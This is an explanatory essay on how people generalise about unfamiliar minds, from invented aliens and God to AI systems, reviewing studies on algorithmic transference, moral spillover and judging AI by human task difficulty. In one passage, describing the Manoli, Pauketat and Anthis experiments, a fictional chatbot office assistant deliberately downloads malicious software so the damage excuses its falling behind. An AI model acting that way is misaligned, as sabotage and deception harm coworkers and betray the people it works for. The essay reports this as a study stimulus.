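Neither Ward nor Jern and Kemp drew the following inference from their results. It is reasonable to assume that members of an alien species have similar bodies. Nearly all the animals a student knows belong to species whose members have the same number of eyes and legs, so a student who draws on that knowledge will make the aliens physically alike, and may well be right. The mistake is to assume that their temperaments, beliefs and customs are just as similar, since humans share a body plan but differ widely in all three.

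The sampling theory doesn't make this error inevitable. Someone could invent alien temperaments by sampling from human groups they know well. Those groups probably have fairly similar averages, while their members vary a great deal. The invented species would then resemble humans on average and vary about as much as they do, so its members would be humans in funny suits, but their world wouldn't be a planet of hats.

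A person who invents a planet of hats has to get the idea of inhabitants who vary so little from somewhere else. It might come from kinds of animals, or from human groups that the person knows only from a distance and already believes to be uniform. The word "species" may encourage people to think of animals, since they use it for animals and seldom for people.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking participants to invent an alien group and then rate ten of its members for aggressiveness, patience and curiosity. The researchers would call the group "a species" for half of the participants and "a people" for the rest. If the inference is right, participants should rate the members of the "species" as more alike. The drawing experiments above can't test this because none of them measured temperament.

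### A God who answers one prayer at a time

Research on how people imagine God gives more direct evidence about minds. Jewish, Christian and Islamic theologians describe a God without human limits, who knows everything and is not confined to a place. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, examined whether people use this concept when they follow a story. Their stories involve a single God, so the results bear on whether people imagine a nonhuman mind as humanlike, but not on whether they imagine the members of a group as alike.

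They wrote eight stories of about 100 words each and played recordings of them to students. After each story, the students answered a few filler questions, such as whether its author was male or female, so that they would remember the sense and not the exact words. The students then heard a series of statements and had about two seconds after each to decide whether the story had included that information. Of the 66 statements, 44 concerned basic facts. The other 22, the "God items", attributed to God some human limit or behaviour that the story hadn't mentioned, so the correct answer was always no.

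In one story, a boy swimming in a river gets his leg stuck between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world at the time, but soon pushes one of the rocks and frees him. One item about God stated that he had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. Many people would assume this, but a God who can do several things at once could have been answering both prayers at the same time.

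On a questionnaire, 94.4% of the students agreed that God can read minds, knows everything and can do several mental activities at once, and none said God is in only one place at a time. Yet on average they accepted 61.2% of the God items, for an accuracy of 38.8%, compared with 86.2% for the basic facts. Students who did well on the basic facts did hardly any better than others on the God items, so poor attention or memory is unlikely to be the main reason for their errors.

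A habit of answering "yes" could also have lowered the scores, since "no" was always the right answer for the God items. So Barrett and Keil asked 13 new students to retell four of the stories in their own words. Of the 52 retellings, 26 added human limits, such as God being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet. Only two added details that made clear God had no such limits.

The stories might make any character seem human, so Barrett and Keil also replaced God with Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer from the year 4093. Uncomp consists of tiny disks covering the whole Earth. It has no central processor, its disks don't move, and it can do many things in many places at once. Fifteen students heard this description twice, and only one made a mistake on a short quiz about it. They then got 49.1% of the Uncomp items right, which was better than the result for God but well below their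 81.5% for the basic facts. Some even remembered Uncomp moving, although they had just answered correctly that it couldn't.

In a further study, 81 students had the printed stories in front of them and as much time as they wanted. The table gives each group's accuracy on the God items (or the equivalent items about another character) as a percentage of its accuracy on the basic facts. A score of 100% would mean that the group was as accurate about the character as about the basic facts.

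| Character | Preparation | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | None | 46.1% |
| God | Instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | None | 62.2% |
| God | Questionnaire about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings | Written descriptions of their God-like powers | 92.5% |

The differences between the top three rows were not statistically significant. Students who had no preparation or only the general instruction treated God much like Superman. Telling people that God is radically different helped no more than telling Ward's students to be wildly different. Students did far better when given a list of the particular ways the characters differed from humans.

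### Did the stories cause the errors?

Barrett and Keil concluded that people have at least two concepts of God, one for stating their beliefs and a more human one for following events. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argued that the wording of the stories could have produced the more human concept. The river story says that "though" God was answering another prayer, he responded to the boy "before long". This contrast makes sense only if answering one prayer normally delays the next. On this view, the students simply understood what the author had implied.

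The airport story supports Westh's point. In the story, God is listening to two birds when a jet lands. He listens to the jet until its engines stop, then finishes listening to the birds. Someone who concludes that God couldn't listen to both at once has paid attention to the order of events.

Westh also noticed that only about half of the limits in the God items apply specifically to minds. Others, such as being in a particular place and moving around, also apply to physical objects. So some of the errors may show that people imagine God as having a location, not that they imagine God as thinking like a human.

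He also doubted the popular explanation that people revert to imagining God as human-like when they have to think quickly. Students who had unlimited time and the text in front of them still made many of the same errors, unless they had been prompted to think about God's powers or had read about Mog, Beebo and Swek.

The results for Mog, Beebo and Swek are the best evidence against Westh's argument, because the stories about them used nearly the same wording and produced few errors. He replied that these students could consult written descriptions, and that a description is a stronger reminder than a questionnaire. He proposed repeating the experiment without the suggestive wording, and expected human-like answers to become less common but not disappear.

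Both sides can therefore agree that readers fill gaps in a story with human limits unless something specific reminds them not to. They disagree about whether readers already think of God as human-like before they read the story or choose that idea to suit the text. If Westh is right, stories may be an especially poor way to imagine strange minds, because a plot needs characters who notice things, want things and act in sequence.

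Some comparisons suggest that people imagine gods as more human-like in stories than in worship. The Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania describe their god EnkAi as fully human-like in myths, but identify him with the sky, the earth and other parts of nature in hymns. In Babylonian and Assyrian religion, the god Girra was literally fire in rituals and a human-like person in stories.

Other work suggests that people are more willing to give God a human mind than a human body. In the first study in *Attributes of God* (2016), participants decided which human properties God could have, and they accepted significantly more psychological properties than physiological ones. Barlev (2019) discusses the proposal that people first form ideas of extraordinary beings by adapting their concept of a person. If so, they can remove the body from that concept and still keep most of the human mind.

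Heiphetz (2015), reviewing research on children and adults, found a similar gap between what adults say and how they respond. When asked directly, adults distinguish God's mind from human minds, but they do so much less in their implicit responses, which often match children's human-like ideas of God's mind. Heiphetz offers three explanations, which could all be true. People may start from a human mind and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring and adjustment and which would fit well with Yudkowsky's empathic inference. They may keep what adults told them about God when they were young. Or the tendency may be a by-product of human evolution.

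Early teaching could explain much of how people imagine God, since many children hear that he listens to them or gets angry. But Barrett and Keil's students had first learned about Uncomp only a few minutes earlier, from a description that ruled out the limits they later remembered. Their errors fit better with starting from a familiar mind and adjusting too little, though Westh's point about the wording applies to the Uncomp stories too.

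## Do people see AI systems as more alike than people?

Psychologists have reported that people see other groups as less varied than their own, whether the groups are races, religions, nationalities or professions. This is called the out-group homogeneity effect. If people also think of AI systems as an out-group, they may expect those systems to be much alike and judge all of them by the behaviour of one.

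### The student from the other university

Quattrone and Jones (1980), in *The Perception of Variability Within In-Groups and Out-Groups*, studied the effect with students at Princeton and Rutgers, which are rival universities. The students watched a video of a young man in an experiment making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. Some believed he attended their own university, and others believed he attended the rival one. They estimated how many students at his university would choose as he had. They generalised more from his choice when they believed he attended the rival university, provided they had no strong expectations about what he would choose.

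One proposed cause is that people know fewer members of other groups. A Princeton student knows hundreds of Princeton students, with varied tastes in music, but may know only two people at Rutgers. Small samples also tend to understate variety. If someone averages the squared distances of *n* group members from their own mean, the result is on average only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the group's true variance, which is half for two acquaintances and 90% for ten.

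Sorting people into groups may in itself also make the members of each group seem more alike. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel argued that when people divide things into categories, they exaggerate the differences between categories and the similarities within them. Motives could also contribute, since psychologists have linked seeing outsiders as alike to a wish for predictability and a need to justify hostility towards them.

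People don't always see a group they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. Simon and Brown (1987) assigned people to groups arbitrarily and found that those in the smaller group saw their own group as more uniform. Results for men and women have been mixed, perhaps because most people know plenty of both. Findings about rival universities may therefore not carry over to AI systems.

### What one member reveals about the next

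Assumptions about how much a group varies matter most when someone has met only one or a few of its members. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked people to imagine exploring a little-known island and finding a blue bird of an unfamiliar species, an obese man with brown skin from an unfamiliar tribe, or a sample of a rare element that conducts electricity. The researchers varied how many examples each person had supposedly seen, and asked what share of all such birds, tribesmen or samples would have the same property.

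People generalised readily from one sample of the element, and from one tribesman's skin colour. They were much more reluctant to generalise from his weight, because they expected members of a tribe to differ in weight but not in colour. This is sensible, and it suggests that people who imagine a planet of hats can reason about variety, and may be reasoning well from a bad assumption about how much the group varies.

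A simple model shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose someone expects a group to average μ on a trait but is unsure about it. Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of their uncertainty about the group's average, and σ (sigma) the within-group spread. If both follow bell curves and the first member they meet scores *x*, their best prediction for the next member is

μ + w(x − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

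The first member someone meets can differ from what they expected because the group's average is different from what they assumed, or because this member is unusual for the group. Only the first reason helps them predict the next member. The weight *w* is the share of the total variance that comes from the first reason, so it determines how far their prediction moves towards the member they have met.

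Suppose a traveller expects some aliens to score 0 for aggressiveness, with τ = 1, and the first one scores 3. If the traveller thinks the aliens vary a lot, with σ = 2, the weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the prediction for the next alien is 0.6. If the traveller thinks they are very similar, with σ = 0.5, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the prediction is 2.4. The traveller is also more confident in the second prediction, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7 instead of 2.2. A traveller who assumes the wide spread would need the average score of sixteen aliens to reach a weight of 0.8.

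The weight also depends on τ. A traveller who assumes the wide spread of 2 but has almost no idea of the group's average (τ = 4) gets a weight of 16/(16 + 4), which is 0.8 again. So people may generalise strongly from one member because they think the group is uniform or because they know little about it, and we can't tell which just from how strongly they generalise.

### One faulty algorithm

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2022), Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Most of the studies were about public services that governments have begun to automate. They found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more readily than from one person's failure to another person, and called this effect "algorithmic transference".

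In the first study, participants read an article, based on a real case, about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, working for the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative American sample and among people who had trained or worked in computing.

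Longoni and colleagues attributed these results to the out-group homogeneity effect. They first had 300 people rate, on a 7-point scale, how far various algorithms and human workers belonged to the same group as themselves. The averages were 1.86 for algorithms and 5.34 for human workers. It is unsurprising that people don't count algorithms as part of their own group, since they would presumably rate any other machine low too, but the ratings don't show that people think algorithms are all alike.

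The second study measured that belief. Participants read that a review in Michigan had found that an algorithm, or a person, got most calculations of unemployment benefits wrong. They predicted how another algorithm or person would perform in Arkansas, then rated how similar all the algorithms or people doing this work across the country were. The average similarity rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Participants therefore thought the human workers were somewhat alike too, perhaps because they all did the same job.

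The prediction gap in this study was 0.67 points, a moderate difference. If the ratings follow bell curves, then roughly 65% of the time a random participant who read about algorithms would give a higher rating than one who read about people. Longoni and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. They attributed 0.48 of the 0.67 points to perceived similarity, and the remaining 0.19 was no longer statistically significant.

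They also tested whether participants blamed a person's mistakes on outside circumstances and an algorithm's on the algorithm itself. Someone may miscalculate because she is having a bad day, for example, which is little reason to expect the same mistake from her colleagues. Participants did attribute the algorithm's behaviour more to the algorithm itself than the person's behaviour to the person, but this explained almost none of the gap in their predictions.

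This mediation result is suggestive, but participants rated similarity only after making their predictions. Someone who had predicted that the Arkansas algorithm would fail might then rate the algorithms as similar because that made the prediction look reasonable.

### Telling people that algorithms differ

Longoni and colleagues avoided that problem in their third study by changing how varied participants believed the algorithms were before they made a prediction. Some of the 403 participants read that different states used different contractors, so the algorithms had little in common. In a separate check with 200 people, this statement greatly lowered the perceived similarity of the algorithms, from 5.34 to 2.63.

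| | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about variety | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Told that the group is highly varied | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The table shows how likely participants, on average, thought it was that another algorithm or person would make wrong calculations. Stressing variety nearly eliminated the difference between algorithms and people, and what remained was not statistically significant. Predictions about people hardly changed, which fits the idea that participants already thought of people as varied.

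This result also suggests that the higher ratings did not come mainly from people expecting algorithms to be bad at the job. None of the studies described so far included participants who read about no failure, so that expectation could have produced the ratings without any generalising. But most of the gap disappeared when participants were told that algorithms differ, which should not have happened if they simply had a low opinion of algorithms.

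However, the statement about contractors told participants that the algorithms were unlikely to resemble each other, which comes close to telling them that the Michigan failure was irrelevant. A public agency that wanted to reassure people this way would need the statement to be true and to reach them as effectively as news of the original failure had.

Another study tested human oversight as a remedy. Participants rated an error as less likely when they read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision (4.30) than when it would work alone (5.39). Longoni and colleagues reasoned that people do not see an algorithm and a person working together as an out-group. A more ordinary explanation is that participants expected the person to catch some of the mistakes, in which case the result is only weak evidence about whether people see algorithms as alike.

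### One badly behaved assistant

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked whether wrongdoing by one AI, and not just a failure of competence such as a miscalculation, affects how people see other AIs. They called this "moral spillover", a term psychologists already used when attitudes to one person's conduct extend to others, such as a criminal's relatives.

In their first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant, who was either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse it for falling behind, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it followed the standard procedure and downloaded software it needed for its work. Giving the chatbot a lazy employee's motive made it rather like a human, but it also kept the two cases comparable.

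Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various good and bad things. Some participants had read about harmless behaviour instead, so Manoli and colleagues could measure how much the wrongdoing changed people's opinions. The benefits studies could not measure this because they compared one failure with another.

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal because the name sounded neither especially human nor artificial. This time participants rated AIs in general and humans in general, instead of only assistants. The table shows how likely, on a scale from 1 to 7, they thought each group was to behave immorally.

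| Group rated | After the neutral act | After the immoral act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, an assistant's wrongdoing damaged the reputation of other assistants of its kind, whether AI or human, and the size of the damage did not differ significantly between the two. In the second, wrongdoing by an AI called Ezal made people think worse of all AIs, while wrongdoing by a human called Ezal had almost no effect on their opinion of humanity. The AI's wrongdoing also lowered ratings of how much moral concern AIs in general deserve, from 4.28 to 3.65. The fall for humans was small and not statistically significant.

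Participants in the second experiment rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about. This let Manoli and colleagues check whether the story about the AI had simply made people more negative about everyone, and their results held after they accounted for this.

Manoli and colleagues suggested that people see AIs as more uniform than humans, but they did not measure perceived uniformity. Between the experiments, they also gave the assistant a name, widened the group, and asked about both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have stopped the human's wrongdoing from spilling over. The wider group seems the most likely reason, since a dishonest personal assistant is better evidence about personal assistants than about all of humanity.

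The title's "double standard" also needs some qualification. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 versus 4.15). Their opinion of AIs changed more, but it was more favorable to begin with, and they already knew that some humans sabotage things at work.

### Is it uniformity or unfamiliarity?

That last point suggests a rival explanation. A single case could have taught participants more about AIs than about humans, even if they thought AIs were as varied as people, because they knew much less about how AIs behave. They had a lifetime's experience of humans (a small τ for humanity in the model), so another dishonest employee should hardly have changed their view of the average person. Manoli and colleagues themselves speculated that people may lack the experience to have stable moral expectations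 of AIs.

Unfamiliarity could also explain some of the results about algorithms, even though changing beliefs about variety changed the predictions in the third study of Longoni and colleagues. Learning that a group is varied should reduce generalising, whatever caused it. In the model, raising σ from 2 to 8 while τ stays at 4 lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.2, although the high τ was what had made the weight so large. The study therefore shows that people take variety into account when told about it, but not that a belief in uniformity caused the original gap.

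Some of the evidence does count against unfamiliarity. In the second study of Longoni and colleagues, participants first read that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. This gave everyone the same starting point, although they weren't told whether algorithms or people had made the errors. Participants also took a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. High scorers showed the same effect as low scorers, and if anything saw slightly more similarity both among algorithms and among people. But the test measured general knowledge, and someone can understand how algorithms work without knowing how often the ones that calculate benefits make errors.

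Attitudes toward technology also seem to matter. In another study, Longoni and colleagues measured people's discomfort with new technology on a 5-point scale and found a significant effect only among those who scored above 3.17. The average score was 3.41, which means many participants did not clearly show the effect. People who dislike technology might see it as more uniform, or they might be readier to expect the worst of it.

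Being outsiders does not alone explain why people generalise. In a further study, participants read about a mistake made by an algorithm, a person or a company, and predicted whether another of the same kind would make it. The averages were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for companies. Participants were presumably outsiders to the companies too, yet they generalised no further from a company than from a person. Longoni and colleagues point out that participants thought people had made the company's decisions, so they may have judged the company as they would a group of humans.

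### Steady machines and slow learners

People may also expect each AI to perform consistently, which is different from expecting separate AIs to resemble each other. Roy Schulman, Yochanan Bigman and Melissa Ferguson reported six studies of this belief, with 2,744 participants, in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a meeting linked to the European Association of Social Psychology. Participants expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's. When an AI and a human changed their performance by the same amount, participants revised their impression of the AI more. This difference disappeared when they received the same information about the variability of both.

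The effect appeared for improvements as well as declines, so dislike of AI is unlikely to explain it. Someone who disliked AI would be slow to give it credit for getting better.

A belief in steadiness could increase generalising between AIs even if people think that AIs differ. Let ν (nu) be the spread of one agent's performances around its own average. When an observer has seen only a single performance, the weight for predicting a different agent becomes

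w = τ² / (τ² + σ² + ν²)

With τ and σ both at 1, an erratic human with ν = 2 gives a weight of 1/6 (about 0.17), and a steady machine with ν = 0.5 gives 1/2.25 (about 0.44). The observer assumes that agents differ from one another equally in both cases, but treats the machine's error as better evidence of what the machine is usually like.

This cannot explain everything Longoni and colleagues found. In their second study, the algorithm or person had got most of a large number of calculations wrong. A bad day can explain one wrong calculation but not thousands, so ν should have mattered little, yet the gap remained.

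In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 participants the same sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher rate of past success raised participants' expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. This seems to conflict with Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson's finding, from a different task, that people learn faster from an AI's record.

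The two findings may be compatible if people think that humans differ more in skill than AIs do. People would then learn more from a human forecaster's good record than from an AI's, because they would be less sure beforehand how skilled the human was. Believing that AIs are alike would make people learn less about an individual AI, but also make them readier to apply what they did learn to other AIs. Neither group of researchers has tested this, and the findings could also conflict because forecasting differs from the tasks in the other experiments.

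In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for generalising. In four experiments in different settings, people generalised more widely from an AI's errors than from comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

That belief alone explains why someone would expect the same AI to fail again, but not why they would expect another AI to fail. If the first system got a calculation wrong, the second might have been right from the beginning and had nothing to learn. People must also believe that the systems share the fault, or at least the inability to correct it. The explanation therefore depends on some assumed likeness between AI systems, though perhaps only in one trait, inflexibility, which would then be their shared "hat".

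### Can people tell AIs apart?

People do not always treat AI systems as interchangeable. At the same meeting, Tobias Wingen, Marlene Altenmüller and Angela Dorrough reported four studies, with 1,752 participants in the United States and Germany, on the political leanings people see in large language models. People trusted a model more when they thought its politics were close to their own. When the researchers changed a model's supposed ideology, people's trust in it also changed. In the title of their talk, the researchers ask whether Gemini is for liberals and Grok for conservatives, which makes sense as a question only to people who think the two models differ.

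These results are compatible with algorithmic transference. A participant who reads about "an algorithm" in Michigan and "an algorithm" in Arkansas learns nothing that distinguishes them. People have more information for distinguishing a chatbot with a well-known name and a reputation. Naming the AI in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment didn't prevent spillover, but people can't learn what kind of AI it is from an unfamiliar name like Ezal.

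Longoni and colleagues published their results in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Many people have since used and compared several AI systems. This experience should make the systems seem less alike if the out-group homogeneity effect comes mainly from knowing few members of a group, but it might make little difference if the effect comes mainly from putting machines in a separate category. Newer experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that people still generalise more from AI errors than from human errors, but without comparable measurements over time, we can't tell whether the habit is weakening.

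Better measurements of perceived variety would help separate these explanations. Longoni and colleagues asked whether algorithms were similar in their "characteristics", without saying which ones. People might think that two algorithms are built similarly but make very different numbers of errors, or the reverse. Konovalova and Pachur (2021) point out in *The intuitive conceptualization and perception of variance* that psychologists know much less about how people judge variance than about how they judge averages. Before mentioning any failure, an experimenter could ask participants what range of error rates they expect among algorithms and, separately, what range they expect the average to fall in. The first range would estimate σ and the second τ.

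### When one failure should count against the rest

Generalising from one AI to another is a mistake only if the systems differ more than people assume. Longoni and colleagues thought this was probably true of American government systems, because agencies either hire various contractors or build their own. Two agencies are therefore less likely to use the same program, though separate contractors could still have trained their algorithms on similar records or taken the same shortcuts. How alike the leading AI models are is a separate question that requires evidence about those models.

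It is correct to treat the members of some groups as nearly identical. If two states run copies of the same program under the same rules, a calculation that goes wrong in one will probably go wrong in the other. This is a real difference between machines and people, since no two benefits officers are copies of each other. The fault may still affect the states unequally, because a program that mishandles cerebral palsy will do more damage where more applicants have it.

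People can be harmed by assuming that AI systems are more alike than they are, or less alike. Longoni and colleagues asked parents, and people expecting a child, how likely they would be to apply for a cash benefit they needed if their state used an algorithm or a person to calculate it. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, the average was 3.97 for those who had read about an algorithm failing in another state and 2.93 for those who had read about a person failing. If their own state's algorithm works well, a family put off by the news could lose money it is entitled to. If both states bought the same faulty program, an official who assumes that every system is different may not look for the fault until people complain.

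## Do people judge AI systems by what is hard for humans?

People also generalise from one thing an AI system does to what else it might do. Someone who sees a chatbot get an easy sum wrong may decide it is useless at mathematics, and someone who sees it pass a medical exam may trust it to add up a shopping bill. Both conclusions would usually be right about a person. They rely on the idea that minds differ mainly along one scale of intelligence, and that a mind high on the scale can do everything a lower one can.

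### Cleverer or stupider than us

A single scale of difficulty is tempting because it works fairly well for people. Someone who can do calculus has nearly always learned arithmetic first, so the harder skill is good evidence of the easier one. A language model learns both from text, and not necessarily in that order. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, a 2026 paper, argues that current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring and correcting one's own work. If so, two tasks that need the same ability in a person may have little in common for a model.

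GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is hard to place on a scale of human ability. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that it scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that most people could not begin to answer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. That score was obtained with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra would rank far above nearly everyone on the mathematics but below many of those same people on the puzzles.

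Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes it as pockets of high competence and holes of high error, and notes that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a success into a failure. A model can therefore be very good on average but hard to use, because its user can't tell where it will fail. In a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

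### What a single mistake implies

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) turned the single scale into a model. Each person or AI has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the probability of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The statistical methods behind most modern standardised tests make the same assumptions. Under these assumptions, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one.

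An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose strong solvers get 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right, while weak solvers get 88% and 12%. Someone who has no idea which kind of solver they have sees one answer.

| What the solver did | Chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|
| Failed an easy problem | 14% |
| Failed a hard problem | 36% |
| Solved an easy problem | 53% |
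| Solved a hard problem | 81% |

These figures are correct only if "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for the solver in question. Dreyfuss and Raux proposed that people use human difficulty even when the solver is an AI, and called this "human projection". In their model, the difficulty that a person attributes to a task for an AI is

δ̃ᴬ = λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

Here δᴴ is the task's difficulty for humans, δᴬ is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 1 assumes that every task is as hard for the AI as it is for humans. The formula follows if people start from human difficulty and combine it with their evidence about the AI. The less reliable that evidence is, the larger λ should be, so a newcomer should project more than an experienced user.

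### School mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was a poor predictor of an AI's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty.

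In the first experiment, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves before giving an estimate, and earned small bonuses for accuracy. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and they didn't tell the people judging ChatGPT about the human test-takers.

| | Random person | ChatGPT |
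|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 64% | 80% |
| Estimate for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Estimate for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |

The participants estimated ChatGPT's average performance almost exactly, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. As problems got harder, their estimates fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. This might mean that they only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. But among the participants most optimistic about people, estimates for people fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT, so the gentler slope may just reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics.

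After making an estimate for a hard problem, participants saw one answer to a different problem and could revise their estimate. By the researchers' figures, expectations rose by about 13 percentage points more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. Expectations fell by only about 5 points more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. So the evidence that hard successes impress people is stronger than the evidence that easy failures put them off.

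Whether the participants were wrong to judge ChatGPT by human difficulty depends on what they could have known. They had no way of knowing that its errors were spread so evenly, and what is hard for humans is sometimes a good guide to what is hard for machines. For example, *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) reported that neural networks did better on the items that people found easy, and learned those items sooner. Dreyfuss and Raux wrote in an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, that people "over-infer". In the 2025 version, they decline to call projection an error, because relying on knowledge of people could be entirely rational for a user who has little else to go on.

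### Morgan and the black box

To test whether experience helps, Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment in which participants could watch an AI solve or fail many problems, each coloured blue or green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then decided who should handle ten more problems of each colour. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was called a "black box", and the instructions did not compare it to a human.

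When the AI was presented as the human-like Morgan, 34% of participants gave it both hard and easy problems, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). The human-like presentation apparently made people more likely to assume that an AI that beats humans at hard problems also beats them at easy ones.

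The black box's effect on decision quality is less certain than its effect on over-use. An earlier sample of 309 participants also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but didn't choose the best policy more often. The researchers suspected that these participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they told the second sample that blue problems were grade-school level and green ones high-school level. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in over-use remained after the researchers allowed for this.

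In the model, someone who projects completely gives the AI a single ability score, which must be either above or below the human score, so they can never settle on dividing the work. Most participants did divide it correctly, even with Morgan, so complete projection describes a minority at most. The mistake also lost fairly few correct answers. Over 20 problems, the best policy would average 14.4 correct answers, and giving the AI everything would average 13.2. Rejecting the AI altogether would average only 10.1, so an easy failure that puts people off an AI could lose them more correct answers than a hard success that makes them rely on it too much.

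### Car seats and baby food

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a set of questions that have approved answers, and shows the answer to the closest match. When it fails, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question.

Some of these failures look more human than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answers the question, but a distracted friend could make the first mistake and would be unlikely to make the second. The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which two users asked the same question in different words and got equally useless answers. Other parents had judged one misunderstanding in each pair to be much more reasonable than the other.

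The 905 participants were mostly women, and all were parents or hoping to become parents. Each saw three good answers from Dewey and then two failures, either more reasonable or less reasonable ones. The less reasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

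Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those are only about 15 people and 6 people, so the choice of link is better evidence. The same chatbot had produced both kinds of failure, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in its quality. But a parent who has seen only five answers can't know that, and might reasonably worry about a system that confuses car seats with food. The experiment also tested a different kind of projection from the mathematics studies. Participants seem to have assumed that questions that look different to a person also look different to the chatbot.

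### How far does one answer carry?

People don't judge everything on a single scale of difficulty. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers then used software to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 judgements in total.

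People may therefore rank difficulty separately within each group of related subjects, instead of on one scale for all subjects. They might expect a model that answers college physics questions to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. One might judge a physics student the same way, but this approach still goes wrong if the model's skills don't cluster as a student's do.

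Judging AI systems by what is hard for humans can even make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagined one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, but the same user may trust the second with all three subjects. If each subject has 100 questions, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The two models are equally useful if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and the weaker model is more useful if a mistake does more harm than that.

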